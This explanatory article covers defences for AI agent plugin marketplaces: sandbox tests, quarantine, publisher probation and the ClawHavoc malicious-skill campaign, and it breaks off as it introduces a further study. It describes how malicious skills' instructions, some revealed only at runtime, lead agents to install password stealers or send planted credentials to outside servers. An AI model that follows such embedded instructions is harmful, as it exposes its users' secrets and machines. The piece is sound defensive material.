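# Sandbox testing and quarantine for new publishers of AI agent plugins

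## Agent plugins and the decision to install them

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by running commands and using tools, with whatever access its user has given it. People extend agents with plugins, which are add-ons often written by strangers. They get these plugins from marketplaces, public catalogues where almost anyone can offer one. A plugin works with the agent's access, so a malicious one can read what the agent can read and send it wherever the agent can send things. To guard against this, marketplaces and users can run a plugin in an isolated environment and watch it (a sandbox test), keep a new release unavailable for a time (quarantine), or put tighter limits on a publisher with no record yet (probation). "Publisher" here means the account that releases a plugin, whoever is behind it.

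### What a plugin consists of

The skill is a typical plugin format. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced it in October 2025 and made it an open standard two months later. A skill is a folder whose only required file, SKILL.md, contains a name, a short description and instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

The standard's website, Agent Skills, divides the use of a skill into three stages. When the agent starts up, it loads only the name and description of each installed skill. When a task seems to match a description, it reads the full instructions. It then follows them, running any scripts they call for. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives the example of a skill for handling PDF files, which includes a program that lists the fields in a form. The agent can run that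 program without reading its code.

Installing a skill is a small step compared with its consequences. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) says that "Installation is a copy", meaning that somebody places the skill's folder where the agent looks for skills. The skill then runs inside the agent's existing session, with the same command line, files, network connection and credentials. Koc, Erichsen and colleagues point out in *ClawHub Security Signals* that, because most of a skill is prose, the danger often lies in what its instructions get a capable agent to do rather than in a harmful program in the folder.

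### Who looks before installing

The usual advice is to read a skill before installing it. Anthropic recommends installing only from trusted sources and auditing anything else thoroughly, starting with its files. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps. Its documentation describes third-party skills as "untrusted code" and tells users to read them before enabling them. Both recommendations assume that a person is present during installation.

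Often no person makes the decision to install a plugin. OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, an early-2026 guide to its marketplace, lists searching for skills, downloading them and updating all of them at once under the heading "Common workflows for agents", and it documents an option that switches off confirmation prompts. agent-skills.md's *ClawHub CLI* reproduces a skill that gives an agent the commands for finding and installing other skills. A user might ask for help with a crowded week without learning that the agent installed a calendar skill from a publisher the user doesn't know.

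An agent's own choice of plugin is a poor substitute for having a person look at it. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) offered four models pairs of skills that were identical except that an adversary had reworded the description of one. The models picked the reworded skill in 77.6% of trials on average.

However, the missing pause for human approval would offer only limited protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which it had replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused the command, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

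Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with its automated check, and they concern single commands, not plugins. Installing a plugin is a rarer and larger decision. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, which suggests that people look more carefully when they are asked less often and about larger decisions. So having a person pause before installation probably helped somewhat, but it was never a dependable check, and there is a good case for replacing it with a systematic one.

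### The ClawHavoc campaign

In early 2026, OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, let new publishers release plugins without a waiting period or a check. According to The Hacker News (2026), the only requirement was an account at least one week old on the code-hosting site GitHub.

The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. It attributed 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Koi wrote its report in the voice of an OpenClaw agent that one of its researchers used for work. The agent had been "pulling new ones regularly" before anyone asked who was vetting the skills.

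The skills were disguised as tools people wanted. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own, and 17 advertised as connecting the agent to Gmail, Google Calendar and similar services. The documentation looked professional, but its prerequisites section listed another program that users had to install, with directions for getting it, and that program was the malware. On Apple computers it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys for logging in to other machines.

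The harmful program was therefore outside the skill. ClawHub distributed mostly text, and the attack worked if a user, or an agent acting for the user, followed its instructions.

Six of the 341 worked differently. One posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, where OpenClaw keeps credentials, to an outside address. Two others were trading tools with apparently working search functions, but a hidden command in the search code gave the attacker control of the machine when somebody ran a search. These cases matter for plugin testing because the plugins do harm only when they are in use.

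Other researchers found the same operation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* (2026) reports that Paul McCarty, a vulnerability researcher, counted 386 malicious skills. Koi and McCarty both traced malware to the same server, so their counts very likely overlap and should not be added together. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, found that a single account had published more than 300 of the malicious skills. That account's skills had almost 7,000 downloads. It is unknown how many of those downloads led to a stolen password, since a download did no harm until somebody carried out the extra step.

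By 16 February Koi had raised its count of malicious skills to 824, in a marketplace that had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The malicious share had dropped to under 8%, but the campaign had spread into every category of skill, and new disguises had appeared, including fake security scanners.

### Scanning comes to ClawHub

ClawHub responded in February by having VirusTotal scan every skill. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub bundles the skill's files and computes a content hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents do. If VirusTotal already has an analysis for that hash, ClawHub uses it. If not, ClawHub uploads the bundle, and a language model reads the instructions and scripts and summarises what they would do, such as download outside programs or access sensitive data. ClawHub automatically approves a skill if the verdict is benign, attaches a warning if it is suspicious, and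 blocks the download if it is malicious. It repeats the scan daily.

The announcement called the scanning "not a silver bullet" and told users, "A clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe." ClawHub also introduced its own scanning system, ClawScan.

Unit 42 (2026), the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then watched the marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills that ClawHub was not blocking. Two of them appeared on 17 May, three months after scanning began. They posed as assistants for users of TradingView, a service for market traders, and closely followed the ClawHavoc pattern, in which a prerequisite leads to a web page with instructions and finally to a password-stealing program. ClawHub's audit had rated one of them "Pass" and had given no verdict on the other. A third skill carried the malware of the original wave in a form that the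 scanners did not handle properly.

The remaining two contained no malware in the ordinary sense. One offered financial advice, and every recommendation included a link that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time after installation. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet for a scheme to inflate the price of a token.

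OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Five cases don't establish a failure rate or show how many skills the scanners did stop. Scanners can be expected to miss new tricks, but the two skills from May are harder to explain away because they used the same lure as more than 300 known skills.

### Five measures applied to a calendar plugin

Suppose an unknown account uploads a plugin to a marketplace. According to its description, the plugin reads the user's calendar and writes a summary each morning. The plugin's folder contains a page of instructions and one short script. A marketplace or a user might take five measures, which address different questions about the plugin.

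A static scan inspects a plugin's files without running them. For the calendar plugin, the scanner would compare the instructions and script with known malware and look for anything out of place, such as a request to install an unrelated program. ClawHub's scans are static. One of its published audits (2026) states that "ClawScan does not execute the skill or run runtime probes". Scanning takes little enough effort to apply to every plugin, but its results are easy to oversell. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) urges marketplaces to be explicit about what a review establishes, since a scan alone can't justify presenting a skill as vetted. ClawHub's current audit page, OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, does tell users that a Pass is no guarantee.

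A sandbox test shows what the plugin does. The tester runs it in an isolated, monitored environment with an invented calendar and perhaps a bait credential, such as a fake password planted to reveal theft. If the plugin produces the morning summary and at the same moment sends the fake password to an unknown server, the tester has found behavior that the description left out. Koc and colleagues consider such testing the most accurate signal of risk, but costly and difficult to run on a whole marketplace.

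Two rates describe how well a scan or test performs. Recall is the share of malicious plugins that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless plugins that it flags. Even a low false-positive rate matters. ClawHub had about 67,000 public skills at the end of May 2026, nearly all of them presumably harmless, so a rate of 1% would wrongly flag more than 600 skills.

Quarantine means keeping a release unavailable for installation until it passes a check or a set time has elapsed. A quarantine based only on time is a waiting period, known as a cooldown or minimum release age in package managers, the programs that fetch software libraries for developers. The calendar plugin, for example, might be held for three days before any agent could install it. The delay is useful only if someone examines the plugin during those three days or a scanner is updated to recognise it.

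None of this establishes who is behind the plugin. Probation puts tighter limits on the publisher, rather than on one release, until the publisher has a record. The marketplace might let the unknown account publish only one plugin at first, or have a person review whatever it uploads. ClawHub's requirement that a GitHub account be a week old was much weaker, since it placed no limits on the account after that. One account went on to publish more than 300 malicious skills. Information about the publisher can also reveal things that the files do not. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's automated review classed as malicious at the end of May, 50 had not been flagged by any of the three scanners that Koc and colleagues compared. The review had relied on the skills' origin, metadata and moderation history.

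Containment limits what a plugin can reach while it is in real use, in case all of these judgements are wrong. A user could let the calendar plugin read the calendar and connect to the calendar provider, and nothing else. The technology may be the same as in a sandbox test, and people use the word "sandbox" for both, but a test ends before installation, whereas containment lasts as long as the plugin is in use. Somebody also has to decide to use containment. In February 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer, quoted by The Hacker News, noted that OpenClaw gave full access to the system unless the user switched on its sandboxing.

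## How a sandbox test runs a plugin and records what it does

In a sandbox test, the tester sets up an isolated machine, leaves bait credentials on it and gives an agent a task that calls for the plugin. Monitoring software records which programs run, which files they touch and what they connect to. The tester then evaluates the record using a set of rules, a model or human review. Research groups handle these steps differently, which affects what a test can catch.

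### Why a skill needs an agent to run it

Researchers were running marketplace add-ons in sandboxes long before AI agents had plugins. Kapravelos, Grier and colleagues (2014), in *Hulk*, tested 48,332 extensions for the Chrome browser. Many extensions do nothing until the browser opens a page with certain content, so the team built bait pages that created whatever an extension looked for. If an extension searched for an embedded frame, for example, the page added one, and the team could watch what the extension did with it. They labelled 130 extensions malicious and another 4,712 suspicious. One extension that injected code into every page had 5.6 million installations.

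To test a voice app for a smart speaker, a system has to talk to it. In *SkillExplorer*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2020) built a system that worked out what to say and answered the apps' questions, and ran it on 28,904 apps for Amazon's assistant and 1,897 for Google's. They found 1,141 apps that asked for private information in breach of the developer rules, and 68 that kept listening after being told to stop.

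A sandbox test of an agent skill needs to include an agent, because the skill's instructions have no effect until a model reads and acts on them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, examined 157 malicious skills and found 84% of the harmful elements in the instruction file and under 9% in program code. A tester who ran only the scripts would miss most of what such a skill can do.

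Using an agent makes the test less predictable, since the agent may overlook an instruction or refuse to follow it. To build *MalSkillBench*, a benchmark for comparing detectors, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) had a model write malicious skills and kept only those whose attack showed up in a sandbox run. About 95% of the skills with malicious code passed, but only 76% of those that worked through instructions alone did, even though the team allowed several attempts at each skill and also counted a skill as passing if the agent spotted the attack and refused.

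### Preparing the machine and the bait

The isolated machine is usually a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and programs. The tester can create one for a single run and then delete it. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes a fresh container for every run, with limits on memory, processor use, network access and time. Liu and colleagues limited each skill to 60 seconds, while the MalSkillBench team allowed six minutes.

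An empty machine is a poor test because it has no data for a malicious plugin to steal. The setup in *From Instructions to Exploits* therefore includes an invented home folder with project files and realistic but nonworking credential files. Liu and colleagues planted fake versions of API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to online services, and SSH keys, which give access to other computers. No ordinary task requires sending these keys anywhere, so a plugin's attempt to send one to an outside server is much stronger evidence against it than a suspicious line of code.

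The decoys in a sandbox have to suit the plugin being tested. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a skill that tidies a user's files and has a rule that sends files of a certain type away for "review". The rule looks harmless on a machine with no sensitive files, but it steals login details if a matching file contains them. The paper's system therefore creates such a file before it starts the agent. When a skill needs a service that the sandbox lacks, such as Gmail, the system supplies a fake version of the command and records how the skill tries to use it.

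*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of bait on detection. Its system first reads a skill's files to work out what the skill might do beyond its stated purpose, then adds only the bait needed to trigger that behavior. On a benchmark containing only harmful skills, the system detected 99.5% of them with this bait and 78% without it.

A test machine should also let suspicious actions go ahead, whereas users want a sandbox to block them in daily work. *AgentSpy* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing agents, explains the difference. When a protective sandbox blocks a forbidden action and tells the agent so, the later steps that depend on that action never happen. This keeps the user safe, but an auditor learns only how the attack began.

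### Giving the agent a task

The agent then needs a reason to use the plugin. Guo and colleagues placed each MalSkillBench skill where OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, looks for skills, then gave the agent a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. For the earlier calendar plugin, the tester might ask the agent to summarise the day's appointments. The request should sound ordinary because the test is meant to show what would happen to an unsuspecting user.

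A single request may trigger only a small part of what a plugin can do. Liu and colleagues had a model write typical, unusual and adversarial requests for each skill and ran every skill three to five times. Lan and Xiao first have a model list the tools a skill could use, such as files, memory or web access, and then write tasks that exercise the risky ones. If a run fails because the setup was incomplete, a second model diagnoses the fault and repeats the run, since a missing file could otherwise make a malicious skill appear harmless.

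A skill may also create files during the run that contain further instructions for the agent. This can be innocent, as when a skill writes a guide to the project it has just examined, but a malicious skill can hide its real instructions until it writes such a file. If the agent follows only the original instructions, the tester will see the skill write a text file but won't see what the text makes an agent do. The test therefore has to give the agent the new instructions too and keep recording.

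### Recording the run

Testers get most of their evidence from system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A plugin's description can be false, but the plugin can't read a file or send data without making these requests. MalSkillBench monitored the agent and every program it started, directly or indirectly, but ignored the agent's connections to its own model provider, which occur in every run.

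Other activity by the agent is harder to exclude, because agents run commands and read files whether or not they have a plugin. For *Beyond Maliciousness*, researchers ran all but three of 6,309 marketplace skills, most of them once and without a comparison run. They discarded any program or tool that appeared in at least half of the runs, assuming it came from the agent. For a smaller group of skills, they repeated the task without the skill. The agent used the command line and read its environment settings in all of these comparison runs, so neither action is evidence about what a skill does.

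To tell whether a skill caused an action, Li and colleagues run each task four times, with and without the skill, on a machine with bait and on one without. If the agent deletes a file both with the skill and in the matching run without it, the system doesn't attribute the deletion to the skill. When the team removed the comparison with skill-free runs, the false-positive rate rose from about 3% to 10%. The extra runs use a lot of computing, and the system's models process about 190,000 tokens (fragments of words) per skill on one benchmark.

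### Judging the record

The simplest judge is a list of rules. *AgentSpy* has rules for four kinds of event:

- reading credentials
- changing or deleting files outside the agent's work folder
- running programs from untrusted places or gaining extra privileges
- contacting untrusted addresses

*From Instructions to Exploits* bases its verdicts on recorded events and fixed rules, and ignores the agent's own opinion. It does this because fixed rules always give the same verdict for the same record, and a plausible explanation from a skill can't change that verdict.

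Rules work less well when the harm lies in what the agent writes. If a skill makes an agent slip biased advice into its answers, the system calls may look normal. MalSkillBench therefore combines rules with a model that reads the evidence, and counts the model's judgement only if its confidence is at least 70%. *Beyond Maliciousness* used one of Anthropic's smaller models to run the skills and, for most of them, a Google model to assess the recordings. The verdicts, which also drew on a reading of the files, stayed the same in 84% of 89 repeat scans, and most of the changes concerned skills that were already under suspicion.

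Testers also disagree about how to classify attacks that the agent refuses to carry out. Lan and Xiao give these cases a separate verdict, "harmful blocked", and count the skill as malicious. Their system reached 88% recall with an 8% false-positive rate on 100 skills, half of them malicious. Li and colleagues count an attack only if it had an effect. When they dropped the step that checks for this, their false-positive rate rose from about 3% to 34%. For a marketplace, Lan and Xiao's policy seems better when the recording clearly shows what the agent refused, since the next user's agent may not refuse, but an ambiguous attempt is a much weaker reason to block a publisher's work.

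Whatever rules a sandbox uses, a person may still have to review its warnings. Liu and colleagues ran 4,287 skills that an earlier scan had flagged as suspicious, and 762 triggered a warning under their rules, for example by contacting an undocumented address. Two researchers read the recordings and code of all 762 and confirmed 157, about one in five, as malicious. Most of the others were legitimate tools that handle sensitive things by design, such as password managers and security-testing programs. Much of the problem is that an honest tool and a malicious one may both read a password and use the network, and a list of separate events doesn't show whether the password was sent.

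### How SkillDetonate tracks a secret

Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, built SkillDetonate, which runs an ordinary agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, in a container. Two monitors run beneath the agent. One records system calls, and the other controls what each program receives when it tries to open a file.

The file monitor treats the skill's own files normally. If a program tries to read a file on a list of sensitive ones, such as those that hold login keys, the monitor returns a marker instead of the contents. The marker is a meaningless label like "#data7", and SkillDetonate records which file it stands for. The monitor reports that any other file outside the skill's folder does not exist. The marker is a kind of bait credential, but a tester who plants a fake password usually has to search the outgoing data for that exact password, and the search fails if a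 program compresses or encrypts the password first.

SkillDetonate tracks the marker in three ways. The first uses the system calls to map programs and files. Once a program has read sensitive data, SkillDetonate treats every file the program later writes as sensitive, along with any program that reads those files. This works even if the data is compressed or encrypted, because SkillDetonate doesn't need to recognise it. The second tracks values inside a single program, where data moves without passing through files.

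The third route passes through the agent's text. An agent can read a password from one file, keep it in the conversation and type it into a command minutes later. System calls alone don't show that the two events are connected. Because the agent has only seen the marker, if the marker appears in a later command, it shows where the information came from.

The verdict then depends on two rules. First, data from a sensitive file must not reach a network address outside an approved list. Second, once the agent has read the skill, the skill may cause it to write only in approved places, such as the skill's own folder, and may not install or run programs from untrusted sources. A breach of either rule counts as a finding.

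SkillDetonate also tests instructions that appear during the run. When a skill writes a new instruction file in its own folder, the system passes the text to the agent in the same session, as though it had come with the skill. The agent acts on the text while the monitors keep recording.

### One credential theft, step by step

Ji and colleagues describe a malicious skill whose instructions get the agent to run a helper script. The script reads the file where Amazon's cloud tools store a user's login keys and sends the contents to an outside server. If that file were on the sensitive list, SkillDetonate would handle the theft as follows.

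The agent receives a task that suits the skill, reads the instructions and starts the script. When the script tries to open the key file, the file monitor returns "#data7" and records which program received it, so the theft can proceed without any real keys. The script then sends "#data7" to the outside server. The system-call record now shows the full path from the key file through the script to an unapproved address, which breaks the rule about secrets.

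If the script compressed the data into a temporary file and left a second program to send it, the path would have two more links but would still run from the key file to the same server. Writing the temporary file would also break the other rule if the file were outside the approved folders. If the instructions had the agent read the keys itself and paste them into a web request, "#data7" would appear in the request.

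A legitimate tool for managing Amazon's cloud services might read the same file and send the keys to Amazon. If Amazon is on the approved list, SkillDetonate would report nothing, whereas a rule that flags every program that reads a credential would raise a false alarm. But this advantage depends on a sensible list. SkillDetonate could wrongly flag a legitimate plugin that sends a credential to a small calendar service the tester had never heard of.

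### What SkillDetonate caught

Ji and colleagues first tested SkillDetonate on 150 malicious skills from SkillJect, a benchmark of skills into which other researchers had inserted malicious instructions. They tested the skills in their original form and in two disguised forms. Recall averaged 97% across the three forms and was at least 95% on each. It was 89% with a third disguise that other researchers had devised. The team also simply asked the same agent and model whether each skill was malicious. Averaged over the original and the first two disguises, this approach caught only 62% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones. So most of SkillDetonate's advantage came from watching the skills run, and little came from the model's judgement.

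The false-positive rate was 2%, but that represents only three false alarms among 150 harmless samples, so the true rate could easily be twice as high. All the samples also came from the benchmark, whereas real marketplaces have many honest skills that broadly resemble ones that steal data. *Beyond Maliciousness* found 397 skills, about 6% of its sample, whose files indicated both access to credentials and a way to send data out. Each of those could cause a false alarm if its usual server were missing from the approved list.

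The team then removed each of the two main mechanisms in turn and reran the benchmark. "Packed" skills here are those whose real instructions appear only while they run.

| Version of SkillDetonate | Recall, all three forms | Recall, packed skills | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.7% | 95.3% | 2.0% |
| Without marker tracking | 95.8% | 96.0% | 16.0% |
| Without following new instructions | 74.7% | 30.0% | 0.7% |

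Marker tracking helps the system clear harmless skills, because without it the system can't distinguish a skill that accesses a sensitive file from one that sends the file away. It hardly changes how many attacks the system catches. Following new instructions causes a few more false alarms, but without it the system misses most of the packed skills because the agent never receives the harmful instructions.

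Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on real attacks, using malicious skills that the MalSkillBench team had collected from public marketplaces. They tested 622 of the 703 skills and left out the other 81 because those attacks would not run in a single Linux sandbox. SkillDetonate caught 87% of the 622, averaged over the original and disguised forms. Most of the misses occurred because the agent read a harmful instruction and didn't act on it. A marketplace would have to decide about the excluded skills too, and if all 81 counted as misses, recall would be about 77%.

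The 622 skills are also less varied than their number implies. According to Guo and colleagues, two accounts published 81% of the full collection, and 86% of the skills used the ClawHavoc trick of presenting malware as a required program. SkillDetonate's rule against installing untrusted programs probably produced most of the detections, so the 87% detection rate is weaker evidence of how well marker tracking copes with real thefts. The result is good evidence that the system can catch one common kind of attack, but not that it would catch 87% of future attacks.

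On these real skills in their original form, a static scanner from the network company Cisco did better than SkillDetonate, catching 98.6% against 87.6%. A scanner can easily catch a campaign that reuses one template hundreds of times. But disguised skills evaded most of the static scanners in the same study, and Cisco's recall on them fell to about 10%, while SkillDetonate's stayed above 80%. These results clearly support using both static scans and sandbox tests, and some newer systems use a scan to choose what the sandbox run should look for.

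When Li and colleagues switched off the part of SkillSentry that reads a skill's files and left only the sandbox runs, recall fell to 8% on one benchmark and 4% on MalSkillBench. They attribute this to untargeted tasks, which seldom meet the conditions that trigger hidden behavior. SkillDetonate doesn't base its tasks on a skill's code either, yet it did far better on MalSkillBench's real skills. The two tests used different selections of skills, and SkillSentry has a stricter standard of proof. It reports only effects that a skill's files explain and that fall outside the advertised purpose, whereas SkillDetonate needs only a breach of one of its two rules. A recall figure for sandbox testing in general therefore means little unless the tasks and standard of proof are also given.

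### Cost and present use

SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 for Cisco's scanner, and uses about 14,000 tokens. At this rate, Koc and colleagues' concern about the resources needed to test a whole marketplace looks overstated. One machine running one test at a time would need about four months to get through ClawHub's roughly 67,000 skills, but a hundred machines would finish in little more than a day. Guo and colleagues put new submissions to the major skill platforms at over 500 a day, and one machine could run 500 tests in about 21 hours. Human review is probably the greater burden, because someone must check each false alarm and each test in which the skill never properly ran.

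Microsoft already runs sandbox tests on extensions for its code editor, Visual Studio Code. These extensions have the same permissions as the editor, so they can read files, start programs and use the network, much as an agent's plugins can. According to Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025), the company checks every incoming package for malicious behavior in a sandbox. Security engineers review flagged packages before the marketplace removes them. Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security* calls the sandbox a "clean room VM", a virtual machine that starts with nothing left over from earlier use.

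The marketplace doesn't publish a new extension or update until it passes an antivirus scan. Microsoft doesn't describe a similar wait for the sandbox result, and it mentions removing flagged packages, which suggests that at least some are already public when that result arrives. In the first months of 2025, the company reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code and removed 110. Those totals also include cases from antivirus scans and user reports, and Microsoft gives no recall or false-positive rate for the sandbox alone.

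## How test results separate malicious, careless and harmless plugins

A sandbox record shows what a plugin did, but not why. A plugin that leaks a password through a programming mistake can leave almost the same record as one that steals it, although the marketplace should treat their publishers very differently. The marketplace also needs to know how often its flags are wrong, because nearly all plugins are harmless and even a good test flags some of those.

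### Intent and exposure

*Beyond Maliciousness* distinguishes a skill's threat from its exposure. Threat is evidence that the publisher meant harm. Exposure is how much damage the skill could do with the access it uses. A skill that manages a company's servers has high exposure even if its publisher is honest.

A malicious plugin is one its publisher built to do harm. A careless plugin has an honest purpose but exposes the user to more danger than that purpose requires. A harmless plugin has an honest purpose and adds no unnecessary danger, though it may still handle sensitive things. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to login details. It counts a credential as leaked if the credential reaches a recipient or channel that the skill neither declares nor needs for its stated job.

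Suppose a plugin backs up a folder of documents to the user's own cloud storage every night. To do this it has to read every file in the folder, read the key to the storage account and send data over the network. It could come in three versions:

- The honest version does only what its description promises.
- The careless version does the same, but it also prints the storage key on the screen, because the publisher forgot to remove a line used for debugging. The agent reads whatever a program prints, so the key ends up in the agent's conversation.
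- The malicious version makes the promised backup and sends a second copy of the files to the publisher's server.

A rule that flags any plugin that reads a credential and uses the network would flag all three versions. To separate them, a tester has to compare where the data went with the plugin's description. If the sandbox contains a bait credential, the tester can find it in the careless version's printed output. The malicious version makes a second upload to an address that the description doesn't mention.

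Testers can't always tell from a sandbox result whether a plugin is malicious or careless. A publisher might collect crash reports to fix bugs and not notice that the reports contain the storage key. The sandbox would record the key going to the publisher's server, just as it would if the plugin were stealing it. The tester would have to look for other evidence, such as whether the plugin's description mentioned crash reports, whether the code disguised what it was sending and whether the publisher's other plugins did the same.

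Liu and colleagues found a real attack that resembles the malicious backup plugin. Someone had copied a legitimate 484-line skill for making presentations and added three lines. The new lines told the agent to run a "backup script", which silently uploaded the user's file to an outside server. A reviewer skimming the instructions could easily mistake the backup step for a sensible precaution.

The strongest sign of bad intent in that case is that a presentation tool had no stated reason to upload anything. Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, 115 did something that two researchers could not have inferred from the public description, most often contacting an undocumented address. Honest publishers have little reason to hide what their plugins do, but they do leave things out. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling Roku televisions, published by a known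 OpenClaw maintainer, that ClawHub's automated review rated suspicious. The skill was genuine, but its description barely disclosed that it could also take commands through the messaging app Telegram, without clear limits on who could send them.

### What skills can do and what publishers declare

Powerful access is too common to count as evidence of malice. *Beyond Maliciousness* profiled 6,309 skills by having a model read each skill's files and list what the skill could do. Half showed evidence that they could run commands on the user's computer. About 35% could read files, 31% could write files, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could use credentials. Seven in ten had at least one of these capabilities.

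Far fewer seemed designed to cause harm. The scanner rated 206 skills malicious and 132 suspicious, together about one in twenty. These verdicts are a model's scores, which human reviewers had not finished checking. The company that builds the scanner also ran the study. About a third of the skills with any sign of threat contained tools for attacking computer systems. Criminals use such tools, but so do security professionals testing their own defences. Whether a marketplace should carry them is a policy question that a better detector wouldn't settle.

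Every skill with a threat verdict had at least medium exposure, but 1,306 skills with high or critical exposure had no threat verdict, four times as many as the 315 that did. Some of the 1,306 could be undetected attacks, though a manual check of 140 unflagged skills found none. A marketplace that looks only for malice would overlook this larger group, in which an honest mistake could do a lot of damage.

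One might hope to find the careless and malicious skills by comparing what they do with what their publishers declare. The skill format has an optional field for this, in which a publisher can list tools that the agent may use without asking. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header used it. Of those 770, 457 (59%) understated what the skill could do, 304 overstated it, and only 166 had an accurate list. (Some lists did both, by omitting one kind of tool and adding another.)

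So many honest publishers get this list wrong that an incomplete one is poor evidence of malice. The field also has no way to declare access to credentials, so the backup plugin's publisher could not use it to disclose that the plugin reads a storage key. The field doesn't restrict which tools a skill can use, although the agent may ask the user before using an unlisted one. Listing too many tools is arguably worse than listing too few, because it switches off confirmation prompts for tools the skill doesn't need.

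### Careless skills outnumber malicious ones

Chen and colleagues measured how often skills leak credentials and how often the publisher intended the leak. They drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from SkillsMP, a large marketplace, and used a static scan to pick out 3,156 that might handle credentials unsafely. They then ran each one in a sandbox with bait credentials that carried a marker unique to that skill.

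The team ran every skill three times on an ordinary task and three times on a task that also made it process hostile content, such as a web page with an instruction to reveal the key. The second test can catch a skill that leaks only when an outsider attacks it. A skill went to human review if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or at least one hostile run.

Three researchers reviewed the 1,427 skills that met this standard and compared each record with the skill's documentation. The table shows their verdicts.

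| When the sandbox recorded a possible leak | Skills | Harmless | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under attack, but not consistently in ordinary use | 237 | 0 | 237 | 0 |
| In ordinary use and under attack | 91 | 0 | 19 | 72 |
| In ordinary use only | 1,099 | 907 | 181 | 11 |
| Total | 1,427 | 907 | 437 | 83 |

The 907 harmless skills were in the review because the sandbox couldn't distinguish a key sent to its proper service from a stolen one. The reviewers cleared them because each transfer was documented and necessary for the skill to work.

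Of the 83 malicious skills, 72 leaked in both conditions, so the pattern of leaks seems to be a good guide to intent. But the table can't show how well the patterns would predict malice in new skills, because the reviewers saw them when they assigned the labels. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that judging intent is subjective, although the three reviewers agreed in most cases.

Of the 520 skills with a confirmed leak, 437 (84%) were careless. In 352 of those, the code printed sensitive values, as in the backup example. Printing them does little harm when a developer runs a program alone, but when an agent runs it, the values end up in the conversation. The files of 107 skills, including some of the 352, contained a key or password that anyone who downloaded the skill could read.

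In 76% of the affected skills, the leak depended on the instructions and code together, so checking only one of them would miss it. For example, the instructions might have the agent collect a key from the user, and the code might then pass it somewhere undeclared.

### Fixing mistakes and blocking attacks

If a marketplace had deleted every skill that the sandbox flagged in this study, it would have removed 16 harmless or careless skills for each malicious one. A careless publisher needs to know what went wrong, so the marketplace can hold the release, describe the problem and accept a corrected version. If the plugin is already public and the danger is modest, a warning to users may be enough while the publisher works on a fix.

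There is some evidence that publishers respond to reports. Chen and colleagues reported all 520 skills to SkillsMP, and developers fixed about 92% of the cases in which a skill's files contained a key. But deleting an exposed key doesn't make it secret again. More than 50 independent copies of the skills still held keys that the original publishers had removed, so the publisher also has to cancel the key.

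When a plugin is malicious, the marketplace should block the release, suspend the account and examine everything else the account has published. *Technical Report* (2026), which covers ClawHub and the 100 most-used skills on another marketplace, found that attackers often upload many malicious skills at a time and republish the same skill under new names or accounts. The marketplace should not invite a malicious publisher to fix and resubmit the plugin, because the explanation would show the attacker what the test had detected.

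Removing one plugin or one account may leave copies behind. After somebody reported a malicious trading skill, maintainers banned its publisher, searched for the skill by name and found four more copies. Chen and colleagues report that the code continued to spread. They traced one malicious payload to 330 files in 70 code repositories, under 15 skill names. Searching for the harmful code or its server address would have worked better than searching by name.

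Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026) describes packages published under three accounts that Microsoft's investigators attributed to a single operator. The packages collected information about developers' machines, and the operator could later switch them to a more damaging attack. A reviewer who saw only one of these packages might mistake it for an honest one that collects too much data. The npm team took down the packages and the accounts.

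An error also does more harm when the response is harsher. An honest publisher can recover from a few days' delay, but a wrongful suspension may remove plugins that many people rely on and damage the publisher's reputation. So it makes sense to hold a release on fairly weak evidence, but to require much stronger evidence, such as a bait credential arriving at an undeclared address, before suspending an account.

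### How much sandbox evidence improves a verdict

In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested how much a sandbox run helps AI models judge whether a skill is malicious. They developed their system on 560 skills and tested it on another 140, of which 80 were malicious and 60 supposedly harmless.

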